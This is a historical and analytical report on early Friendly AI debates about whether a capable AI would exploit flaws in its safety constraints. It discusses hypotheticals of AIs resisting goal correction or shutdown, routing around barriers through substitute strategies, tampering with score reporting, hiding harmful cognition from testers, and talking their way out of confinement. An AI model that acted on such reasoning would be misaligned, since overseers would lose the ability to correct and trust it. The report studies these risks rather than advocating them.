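# Would a capable AI find and exploit flaws in its own safety constraints? The early Friendly AI debate and the evidence since

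## The question, the people and the terms

Between 2000 and 2006, people on two internet mailing lists argued over whether an advanced AI would find a way past its safety constraints. In this report, a safety constraint is any goal, rule, design feature or outside barrier that designers use to keep an AI from doing harm. An AI exploits a constraint when it uses a flaw in the constraint to do what the designers wanted to prevent, whether or not the AI is hostile.

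In a stock example of this worry from the time, programmers ask a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. More computing power improves its chances, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing humanity in the process. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length treatise on designing benevolent AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) recalled hearing this version from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Now suppose the programmers foresee the danger and forbid the AI to take apart any inhabited planet. It might use only the uninhabited ones, or it might take apart the Sun, which would leave the Earth intact but kill everyone on it.

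People still disagree about cases like this. In *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that the AI will get around the rule and then around every patch to it, so designers would do better to build an AI that doesn't want to break the rule. Another replied that this holds only for a particular kind of AI and a particular kind of safeguard. Programmers could, for instance, make the AI distrust some of its own calculations and ask people about them. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because whether the Sun is safe depends on design details the story leaves out.

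The popular model of built-in rules came from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which first spelled out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). A robot must never harm a person or stand by while one comes to harm; it must obey people, except where obeying would break the first law; and it must protect itself, except where doing so would break either of the others. The model appeals partly because a ban on harming people allows no exceptions, and so seems to offer nothing to exploit. Fiction writers saw the problem with this early. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in a chronology of ideas about AI risk, describes a story (Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", from 1947) in which machines ordered to guard men from harm meddle in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists, without breaking any rule. Yudkowsky dismissed Asimov's laws as a "blatantly anthropomorphic literary device"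 because they assume a machine with human-like urges that must be restrained.

### Four conditions

For the Sun to come apart in the example, four things must all be true:

- The constraint has a flaw, meaning that some route to the harm lies outside it.
- The AI finds that route.
- Something in the AI's goals favours taking it.
- The AI can act before anyone notices and corrects it.

If any one of these conditions fails, the harm does not happen through an exploit. For example, if each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones above it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent. Lowering just one of those chances to 1 per cent brings the total below 1 per cent. So a designer who could be nearly certain about the AI's goals, or nearly certain of catching it in time, could be careless about nearly everything else.

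In practice, the conditions are connected. A more intelligent AI is more likely to find a flaw, and it probably leaves people less time to react. It can also do more things, so there are more actions that a written rule could fail to cover. It is much less obvious whether greater intelligence also makes an AI more inclined to use a flaw, and much of the argument on the lists was about that.

### Supergoals and subgoals

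Participants spoke freely of what an AI "wants". Yudkowsky gave the word a mechanical sense, in terms of supergoals and subgoals. A supergoal is a state of the world that the AI values for its own sake. A subgoal is one it values only because it expects it to lead to a supergoal. For example, a person who opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money doesn't value any of these steps for its own sake.

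In his worked example, an AI assigns a desirability of 23.75 to some outcome A and 8.94 to A's not happening, so bringing A about is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If A's desirability later falls to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06. Because E is valued only for leading to A, its worth also falls, to 8.35.

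The same arithmetic applies to a prohibition. Suppose E is a harmful act that the programmers rule out, and another harmful act, F, has an 80 per cent chance of leading to A. F is worth 11.85, so the AI loses 0.44 by switching to it, and the prohibition on E does not lower F's value. If the AI instead counts the harm itself as a loss, F loses its appeal for the same reason as E, even if nobody thought of F beforehand. Much of the disagreement over loopholes comes from some people picturing the first case and others the second.

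### Seed AI and hard takeoff

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly. In the version Yudkowsky imagined, the AI understands its own source code well enough to redesign itself, and each improved version then designs a better one. The nearest thing to a precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, including rules for rewriting other rules. Many of the rewrites crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. Yudkowsky called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though one without general intelligence.

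If that cycle runs fast, the result is a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. Eugene Leitl's *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000) illustrates the speed with a mind sped up a million times, which would have almost three thousand years to think in one outside day. This is speculation about a machine that nobody had built, and the factor of a million is an assumption. A seed AI can read and rewrite the code that contains its safeguards, and in a hard takeoff its programmers may have no time to notice that it has done so.

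### Where a constraint can sit

Designers can put a constraint in an AI's goals, its architecture or its surroundings. An AI with a constraint in its goals might count human deaths as a bad outcome and so reject plans that cause them. A constraint in the architecture might make the program save the AI's state and halt when self-improvement suddenly speeds up. Operators can constrain the surroundings by keeping the machine off the internet.

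These boundaries are not sharp. The automatic halt, for example, is part of what Yudkowsky called "controlled ascent", the principle that an AI's self-improvement should not outrun its programmers' guidance. He suggested a program feature that triggers without the AI's agreement for a very young AI, and an injunction that the AI itself holds, to slow down and consult the programmers, for a more developed one. The safeguard is the same in both cases, but it can fail in different ways. An AI could learn to keep its measured rate of improvement below the level that triggers the halt. It can hardly get around an injunction it sincerely holds, but it might stop holding it.

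Where a constraint sits also determines which of the four conditions it affects. A barrier in the surroundings hides routes from the AI and gives people time, but it doesn't change the AI's goals. A constraint in the goals affects motive, and if it fails, it does nothing to slow the AI down.

### The lists and the participants

The older of the two lists, extropians, drew transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described it as a place for spectacular technology, futuristic science and heated debates about policy in the remote future. He also reported complaints that it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. In response, he set up a small restricted list for people who wanted to hasten the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence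 by technology. Next came SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", whose first email the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* says the list was created around 2001, but the date of an email is better evidence.

The SL4 list had a moderator, and its founder calls it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002). An early member recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started* that artificial general intelligence was the big subject there, and that an important question was whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, though some of his remarks about loopholes sound reassuring when read alone.

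On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose, according to the *Timeline*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, and which stays that way as it grows more capable. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Samantha Atkins, another participant in these debates, is a different person from the two founders.)

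### What they were disputing, 2000 to 2006

Within weeks of the founding, the extropians list had a long thread titled *Why would AI want to be friendly?* On 5 September 2000 someone posting as Zero Powers asked whether an AI past the human level would begin to wonder whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders. xgl (2000), another poster, answered that self-interest is an evolved adaptation and fairness mostly a human concept. These two, at least, were both arguing about motive.

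The next day Jason Joel Thompson asked whether superior intelligence must include the ability to detect and get around whatever limits it. His question was mainly about finding the flaw. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals. He in effect accepted most of what Thompson had said about ability, since he thought people could not specify an AI's means past a certain level of intelligence, but he held that programmers could still set its ends.

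Leitl posted from a Munich university address and was among the most pessimistic people in the thread. After J. R. Molloy proposed using some AIs to police the rest, Leitl asked on 7 September what would happen if a seed AI needed only five minutes to take over the world's networks.

The sharpest apparent disagreement came at the end of the month. Franklin Wayne Poley had said that a machine will act according to its programming. Leitl answered on 28 September that people do too, and that all matter follows Schrödinger's equation, but that nobody can use that knowledge to rule out a given action with complete certainty. Two days later Yudkowsky told a poster named Emlyn not to worry about loopholes, since a properly built AI would not want to exploit them. Both could be right, because Leitl doubted that anyone can show a flaw to be absent, while Yudkowsky thought a flaw harmless if nothing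 in the AI's goals favours using it. Yudkowsky's answer does not fully address Leitl's doubt, though, because someone who cannot rule out an action may not be able to vouch for the AI's goals either.

*Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001, after several drafts. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky ran the first two AI-box experiments, role-played tests of whether a confined AI could talk a person into releasing it. A third followed in August 2005.

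On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin raised a different objection in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). He argued that the corporations and governments that own the most powerful AIs will choose the AIs' values, and will choose profit or power unless public regulation stops them. Such an AI could do great harm without exploiting any flaw, since its constraints would be working as its owners intended. The four conditions do not cover this case. According to Hibbard, Goertzel suggested that a key difference between the two sides was how quickly each expected the Singularity to develop, which brings the argument back to whether anyone would have time to correct a mistake.

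In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Collective Volition, a new theory of what a Friendly AI should aim at. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found it an improvement over the earlier guidelines but complained that it still discounted politics.

In August 2005 Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist on SL4, posted *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005). It assumed that a seed AI would have an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do, with curiosity as the default. That October he and Michael Wilson argued over whether anyone could rule out flaws in advance. Loosemore thought that asking for a proof about the behaviour of a general AI made as much sense as asking for a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*,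 answered that an AI open to formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would resemble software more than a living thing. Here too both could be right, Loosemore about AIs that resemble organisms and Wilson about AIs designed from the start to be verified.

By June 2006 the argument had moved to the goals themselves. In a draft chapter, Yudkowsky had criticised Hibbard's 2001 idea of hard-wiring superintelligent machines to recognise and value expressions of human happiness. Hibbard objected. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that he had singled Hibbard out only because Hibbard had published a mistake that other AI researchers had also made.

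## Would a smarter AI want to remove its own limits?

An AI will exploit a flaw in a constraint only if its goals give it a reason to. Several people on the lists thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to have such a reason whatever goals it started with, because getting past limits is part of what intelligence does. If they were right, choosing an AI's goals carefully would achieve little, since the AI would eventually discard those too.

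### Intelligence and limits

On 5 September 2000, the day before he asked his question about limits, Jason Joel Thompson agreed that designers would be smart to copy the pleasures and pains that guide people, for example by making an AI happy when it makes humans happy. He doubted that this would last, because people try to free themselves from their built-in responses, and an AI whose workings are easier to alter should be better at it. He wrote that sleeping made him feel good, but that he would bypass that response if he could do so without nasty side effects.

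Yudkowsky replied to the next day's question that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals. The reply is terse but contains a good argument. Thompson had asked about factors that limit an intelligence's "efficacy", which is always relative to a goal. If an AI's supergoal is to prevent deaths, a slow processor or a locked door limits its efficacy, but the supergoal itself doesn't, because without it the AI would have nothing to be effective at. The same is true of Thompson's own example, since he presumably wanted to be rid of sleepiness so that he could use the hours for something else.

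Two weeks later Thompson made the case more strongly. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that starts out friendly and aims to stay friendly through any change in its design, and had asked what could make it stop being friendly. Thompson listed self-interest, increasing fitness, and the AI's examination of its own "arbitrarily limiting initial parameters". He reasoned that friendliness limits what an entity can do, and that intelligent entities often examine and thwart such limits. He expected the reply that designers could add a wish to stay friendly. He had a similar wish himself, to keep his appreciation of sunsets even if he would get more done without it. But he thought such a wish might last only "a clock cycle or two", since some list members would say that a really intelligent Thompson would overwrite it.

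The sunset example seems to weaken Thompson's argument. Getting more done is worth something to him only because of the things he values, including sunsets. Saying that the intelligent choice is to erase the desire for them assumes that productivity matters more, which is a claim about values, not intelligence. The appeal to self-interest has a similar problem. An AI that must keep running to help people has a reason to protect itself, but only because it wants to help people.

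The argument from fitness is harder to dismiss. Thompson wrote that the only fundamental selection pressure is to stay alive, and that whatever is good at this will persist, friendly or not. In a population of AIs that copy themselves with small variations, the less scrupulous ones may come to outnumber the rest, even if no single AI wants to change its goals. Yudkowsky's distinction between supergoals and subgoals doesn't address this. Thompson suggested making friendliness advantageous to an AI, for instance by staying ready to unplug it, though he expected an intelligent entity to find a way around that too. He also suggested that humans should become the superintelligences.

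### Genes and contraception

In February 2002 Zero Powers, who had also taken part in the 2000 thread, returned to the subject with an example from biology. He supposed that any problem-solving AI would have a general routine for looking at a picture and working out how to improve it. Damien Sullivan, another poster, told him to define improvement, because improving the picture of a rocket engine differs from improving the picture of one's own place in the world. Sullivan described an AI developed from a command shell, a program that waits for typed instructions. Its makers give it a larger vocabulary, then concepts, then enough awareness to notice when it is stuck. He saw nothing in this process that would push it towards independence.

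Zero Powers liked the idea and said it resembled the "dumb" AI he favoured. He worried about an AI that enhances itself and learns ever faster. "Friendliness cannot be imposed on one's superior," he wrote, and he gave human genes as an example of a failed attempt. Genes made humans more intelligent, which for a long time helped the genes spread. But people now use contraception to have sex without the children it evolved to produce. The analogy deserves attention because it is a real case in which a process produced something much more intelligent than itself and lost control of it.

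Yudkowsky replied that people's ability to resist evolution itself evolved. Humans compete partly by arguing about each other's motives, so they have adaptations for arguing about morality and for choosing new moralities. He suspected that these adaptations once had little effect on that resistance. Their effect grew as people accumulated recorded arguments, understood their own minds better and acquired technology such as contraception. Contraception works against the genes, he argued, because evolution made people want sex without tying that desire to reproduction.

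Zero Powers then asked whether people would have stayed loyal to their genes or gone on enjoying themselves if nature had told them that their love of food and relatives and their hatred of pain were only subgoals for spreading genes. Sullivan thought the difficulty lay elsewhere. People evolved to want sex, and perhaps to feel affection at the sight of a newborn baby, but not clearly to want children. If they had evolved to care about their genes above everything else, there would be no conflict for nature's honesty to resolve.

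On this account, humans never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they could not have thrown it off. They had desires that used to result in children, and they used their intelligence to satisfy those desires more directly. The analogy is therefore weak evidence that an intelligent being discards its goals. It is much better evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce a being that wants another, which should worry designers at least as much. Yudkowsky imagined programmers building a goal system deliberately, but developers today largely shape their models by rewarding behaviour in training, which is closer to what evolution did. So Zero Powers may have been right that people will fail to make their superiors friendly, but for a different reason than he gave, because people instil only a stand-in for friendliness.

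Zero Powers also made a more general argument. He assumed that the AI would be curious, generally intelligent and self-aware, and held that these properties inherently conflict with Friendly AI. He offered to explain the conflict in full if Yudkowsky could not see it. Self-awareness is the most likely source of the conflict he had in mind, and Sullivan had a good answer to that. He said that being aware of oneself doesn't make one care about oneself, just as being aware of sparrows doesn't make anyone care about sparrows. Concern for oneself needs a separate mechanism. He added that most humans are not driven above all to be free and independent, and that many prefer to serve others as long as those others respect their dignity.

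### Understanding one's own motives

Richard Loosemore assumed that a seed AI would have a motivational system underneath its intelligence. Such an AI could read its own blueprint and see which module produces which desire, and Loosemore worried that this knowledge would weaken the desires' influence on it.

Brian Atkins, one of the Singularity Institute's founders, disagreed. He argued that an AI with access to its own motives would not automatically want to reform them, because its wants come from its goal system. He asked where in the running of its software an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would decide to override that goal, and answered, "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants."

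Loosemore answered with an example from his own life. Under stress he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and later regretted it. He would have switched off his "anger module" permanently if he could. He said this wish "came from pure self-knowledge", not from a new module that wanted the anger gone. He argued that past a certain threshold of understanding, an AI's original motives would no longer fully govern it. Where it ended up would depend on a feedback loop between what it understood and which motives it chose to switch on or off.

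The example doesn't fully support this claim. Loosemore regretted shouting because he cared about his son. A father who didn't care could understand his own anger equally well and feel no regret. Through self-knowledge, Loosemore could identify which part of him was causing the shouting, but he saw it as a problem because of his affection. Atkins's question therefore still applies to an AI with a single goal, though Loosemore has a point about an AI with conflicting motives, because self-knowledge could determine which of them prevails.

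Unlike Thompson and Zero Powers, Loosemore drew an optimistic conclusion. He asked readers to imagine an AI that looks inside itself and finds only curiosity. It wonders what other pleasures would be like, and realises that it could choose to enjoy anything, including making paperclips. Borrowing terms from infinite series, Loosemore called some of the motives it could choose "divergent", such as a love of axe-murder or complete amorality, because sooner or later they risk wiping out all sentient beings. He called compassion for sentient beings "convergent", because an AI that adopts it will restrict its later experiments on itself. He expected the AI to lean slightly towards compassion, because it would understand that sentient beings had produced its own thinking, but he did not think this was guaranteed. An AI that started out violent would face the same choice. If it never became lucid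 enough to notice the choice, he thought it would only do damage in the lab until somebody shut it down.

He also considered what would happen if a "leaner and meaner" rival appeared elsewhere, a concern close to Thompson's worry about fitness. He answered that the first compassionate AI would shut down its rivals until it could redesign their motives.

Loosemore's argument is weakest at the point where the AI makes its choice. He said the AI would have "no criteria either way" and would still lean towards compassion. But an agent with no criteria has no reason to lean in any direction, and a preference that rare and fragile things should survive is already a motive. Perhaps curiosity could supply that preference, since a universe without minds would contain less to learn about, but then the original motive would still be governing the choice.

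Loosemore later developed the idea in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He argued that scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something terrible are logically incoherent, and that such an AI would most likely detect the incoherence in its own design and correct it. Yudkowsky had once been even more optimistic. In 2004 he admitted that he had wrongly believed superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent. He traced the mistake to years of hearing that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had led him to the wrong conclusion about AIs.

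### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

Most of these arguments go from what an AI could do to what it will do, and leave out motive. Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, calls this step the giant cheesecake fallacy. This is the draft chapter that Hibbard objected to, and it was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. In the passage that LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes, someone reasons that the size of the cheesecake a person can bake depends on intelligence, so a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

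The prediction that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would has the same gap, as does the hopeful forecast that an AI able to cure every disease will do so. Yudkowsky also applied the point to an objection he often heard, that Friendly AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could modify its own source code and so break any constraint. He agreed that such an AI could do this, but answered that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die.

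Identifying the fallacy shows only that the argument doesn't support the prediction about source code. The prediction might still be true if there were another reason to expect the motive. The pill example is a stronger objection than the cheesecake example because it suggests that an agent would usually have a reason to refuse the change.

### Judging new goals by present ones

The reasoning behind the refusal runs as follows.

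1. An agent chooses between actions by predicting their consequences and scoring those consequences with its goals.
2. Changing its own goals is one of the actions open to it, so it scores that too.
3. The main consequence of the change is that a later version of the agent will work towards something else.
4. The agent scores this future with the goals it has when it chooses, since the new goals are not yet in place.
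5. A later version that works towards something else will usually achieve less of what the present goals call for, so the change scores badly.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, describes a chess-playing robot that will resist attempts to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Suppose the unaltered robot expects to play 1,000 more games of chess, while the altered one would play 500 of chess and 500 of checkers. The two futures would be worth the same under the altered goal, which counts both games, but the robot decides by its present goal, under which they are worth 1,000 and 500. Greater intelligence helps the robot predict the consequences of a change, but it still judges them by its present goal. So if the argument is right, a smarter agent should guard its goals more reliably, which is close to the opposite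 of what Thompson expected.

Omohundro (2007) had given the argument its best-known form a few years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* held that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving and protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals intact. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published the transcript of a ten-minute summary of the paper that he gave in Memphis in March 2008. He explained that self-modification is delicate because the benefits of a better algorithm and the damage from a slight accidental change of goal both last for the whole of the AI's future. He therefore expected AIs to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write their goals down explicitly. He described an agent that loves books but, after a suggestion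 from a malicious arsonist, ends up with the goal of burning them.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An AI might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as wanting their stored value to be zero. It might delete part of a bulky goal description that it never expected to use. Or it might acquire a taste for revenge and show it to rivals so that they believe its threats. His 2013 page adds AIs that change their goals under pressure, such as a very poor one that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. Omohundro considered all such cases rare. They may be less rare where many AIs compete, since threats and bargains matter most there.

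Philosophers now discuss the idea under the heading of instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) calls a goal convergent if it is useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. Preserving one's final goals is often proposed as an example.

### What the mathematics requires

Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines, proved a version of the claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and asked when the argument fails.

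They imagined an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a score between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the AI's goal with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Whether the AI uses the command depends on how it evaluates plans. They call an agent hedonistic if it scores the future by the goals it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present goals but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present goals but foresees that its later self would act on the new ones.

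Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady score of *s* per step then adds up to *s* / (1 − 0.9), or 10*s*. If honest chess earns 0.6 a step and careless chess earns 0.1, then, ignoring the step on which the AI makes the change, the three agents value their options like this:

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing its goal | Result |
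|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, may do so by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time. But the theorem is about perfectly rational agents that know what each change would do, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. It doesn't rule out the chess AI keeping its goal and tampering with the program that reports its score.

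### Where the argument stops

Much depends on the fourth step, in which the agent scores the future with its present goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require this. It claims that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it stops taking those means, it no longer has the goal. In one of the paper's cases, as simplified by a critic on LessWrong, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. On the first day she paints as she should, and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will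 prevent it.

The critic seems right about Marian as most people would imagine her. In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter drew a more useful distinction between agents that score every future moment by today's values and agents that score each moment by the values they will have then. The second kind is the hedonistic agent again, and the commenter noted that it would like to give itself very easy goals. The commenter expected AIs to be of the first kind, because humans roughly are and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. One co-author found this plausible and said the paper was aimed only at the claim that rationality alone guarantees stable goals. So it looks like an AI may or may not get stable goals from its design or training. This is less than Omohundro claimed, but it doesn't support Thompson either,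 since an agent that is free to drop its goals still has no particular reason to.

An AI that keeps its goals stable will keep bad goals as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers specify the wrong goal and then try to correct it. If they intend the goal to develop as the agent learns, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in 2002, when he told Zero Powers that the goals of a plain goal system would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even in cases that people would call stupid and wrong. He proposed that the AI treat its current goals as an approximation that might be mistaken.

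The argument also assumes that the agent has a coherent set of goals to judge by. Omohundro thought AIs would become coherent under pressure. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He expected a self-improving AI to find such flaws in itself and remove them if this did not take too many resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the picture of an AI as an optimiser with one overriding goal, arguing that the many values implicit in texts cannot be reduced to a single function. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues on logical grounds that surviving may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving the whole set. For example, staying on could help an AI cure a disease but conflict with its goal of letting people switch it off.

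The same point applies to whether an agent keeps its goals. An agent with many goals may well give up one for the sake of the others, as Thompson would have given up sleep and Loosemore his temper. Loosemore seems correct that nobody can easily predict such an AI's final motives from its initial ones.

An AI might also lose its goals without choosing to. In 2002 Leitl asked how interests encoded in a seed would persist as the seed grew in size and complexity. Wanting to keep them does not guarantee that they will persist. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter compares the problem to chip design. Engineers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, so they use formal proof to check it beforehand, and he hoped a self-modifying AI could do something similar. But theorem-provers at the time could not design and verify even a whole chip without human guidance.

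Thompson was largely right about constraints that lie outside an agent's goals, because an agent that protects its goals has no reason to protect those constraints. Omohundro said in the same talk that if designers put operating-system barriers around an AI's code to stop it from improving itself, and improvement would serve its goals, the AI "will treat any barriers as problems to solve".

In Omohundro's next example, the designers do work on the AI's motives, giving it a revulsion to changing its own source code. He predicted that it would build other agents to run the modified computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code to make the changes. This looks like the murder pill case with the opposite result. The difference, as before, is between ruling out an act and counting the harm itself as a loss. Yudkowsky objects to people dying, however it happens, while the AI's revulsion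 covers only one act. The AI will therefore look for the closest substitute, which later writers call the nearest unblocked strategy. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the AI averse to the result itself, which requires knowing how to describe that result.

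## Why designers were told to assume that constraints fail

An AI's designers can't be sure what goals it will end up with or how good it will become at finding flaws. *Creating Friendly AI* handles this uncertainty by using conservative assumptions, as engineers do. A conservative assumption in this sense is the one that makes the design task harder, and designers adopt it for safety whether or not they think it is true.

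Yudkowsky explained the idea with a toll bridge. To be cautious, someone estimating the bridge's income would assume that half as many people will drive across as expected, while an engineer would assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both are being cautious, but their traffic figures differ by a factor of twenty.

A futurist who wants a reputation for sobriety will predict slow progress and modest machines, but a designer who plans for the same slow progress will be underprepared if progress is faster. Yudkowsky therefore wanted designers to think about an AI with its own strong nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule) rather than one that controls a city's traffic and depends on people for everything else. An AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly when it controls traffic, but an AI that stays Friendly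 when it controls traffic might not if it had nanotechnology.

A few pages earlier, Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". He added that it is conservative to assume that AIs "cannot be forcibly constrained". A forcible constraint works against what the AI is trying to do, like a locked-down network or an off switch that the AI doesn't want pressed. An AI's own aversion to killing people isn't forcible in this sense, so the assumption doesn't cover it; if it did, designers would have to assume that every safeguard would fail.

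### The two tables

*Creating Friendly AI* sets out the assumptions in two tables. The first contrasts a careful futurist with a careful designer. The futurist assumes that an AI improves itself slowly and with human help, that it must be nearly as intelligent as a person before a takeoff can start, and that the takeoff lasts months or years. The designer assumes that the AI directs its own rapid changes, that even a system without general intelligence can start them, and that superintelligence follows within weeks or hours. Under the designer's assumptions, Friendliness has to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, worldview and philosophy.

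The futurist also assumes that an AI will be part of the world economy and will have to cooperate with people to survive, whatever its goals. The designer can't count on this, because an AI might have independent nanotechnology. Such an AI has little need to trade with anyone or fear reprisals, so bargaining and deterrence may not work on it.

In the last row of the first table, a futurist can assume that somebody will pull the plug if the first version goes wrong, but a designer should assume that the first AI to pass the human level must contain no error that people cannot recover from. Yudkowsky thought programmer error "nearly certain", and he was asking that errors be repairable, not that there be none. For example, suppose a programmer wrongly teaches an AI that surgery always harms the patient. The mistake does little damage if the AI asks about surgery and accepts the answer. But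 if the mistake is in the part of the AI that accepts answers, people may be unable to fix it, because the AI needs that part to accept a correction.

The second table covers the hardware, the AI's mind and the people who build it. Its most important row for later debates is about hidden cognition. An optimistic designer assumes that people can watch the AI think and know for certain that it is Friendly, while a conservative designer assumes that the AI's thinking is opaque and that it "would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly cognition if it tried".

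If that assumption is true, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an AI is Friendly. Suppose designers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is hiding harmful goals, and a Friendly AI would pass their tests 99 per cent of the time. If an AI hiding harmful goals would pass only 20 per cent of the time, passing lowers the 10 per cent chance to about 2.2 per cent. If it would pass 95 per cent of the time, passing lowers the chance only to about 9.6 per cent, so the designers learn almost nothing from the result.

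Other rows in the table concern whether an AI's training lasts. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can change any part of it, whereas an optimist might hope that the AI can't rewrite the goals its programmers gave it. An AI that can rewrite its goals may undo a change the programmers make the next time it redesigns itself, unless its beliefs about its goals also reflect that change.

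If there are many AIs, a designer should assume that a single unFriendly one, "possibly among millions", can severely damage humanity. The optimistic alternative is to assume that a major harmful act would need a majority of the AIs to agree to it. If a million AIs each have a one in 100,000 chance of turning out unFriendly, about ten of them will. Those ten could not do major harm if it required a majority, but on the conservative assumption any one of them could.

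Finally, designers should assume that they have made fundamental philosophical errors. Such an error would do the most harm in the AI's goals, so expecting forcible constraints to fail doesn't by itself justify putting all the effort into the goals. Yudkowsky's answer was an AI that can find and repair its makers' mistakes. Designers who are less confident that this would work have a reason to keep the constraints as well, even while assuming that they may fail.

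### What Yudkowsky expected

It is easy to mistake the tables for predictions, partly because some of the entries were also predictions. For Yudkowsky, a hard takeoff was both a conservative assumption and a forecast. On other points he planned for something that he did not particularly expect:

| What designers should assume | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| A hard takeoff | The same, as the likeliest outcome |
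| Programmers make serious mistakes | Programmer error is nearly certain |
| The AI has independent nanotechnology | The same, as a result of the takeoff |
| There are many different AIs, perhaps evolving | A single seed AI, by default |
| The AI runs on error-prone, irregular hardware | Ordinary multiprocessor hardware, at least at first |

Evidence bears differently on the forecast of a hard takeoff and the rule of designing for one. Years of slow progress would count against the forecast, but they would not make it wrong to design for a hard takeoff, just as a month of light traffic would not justify weakening a bridge. The design rule also doesn't support the claim that a hard takeoff will happen.

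In 2001, Yudkowsky's rules for designers were more pessimistic than he was. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that even after he took up Friendly AI, he didn't emotionally believe that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because he doesn't really believe that an accident is allowed to kill him.

That has changed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This is a forecast, and the tables never offered the kind of support it needs.

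### A small chance of a very large harm

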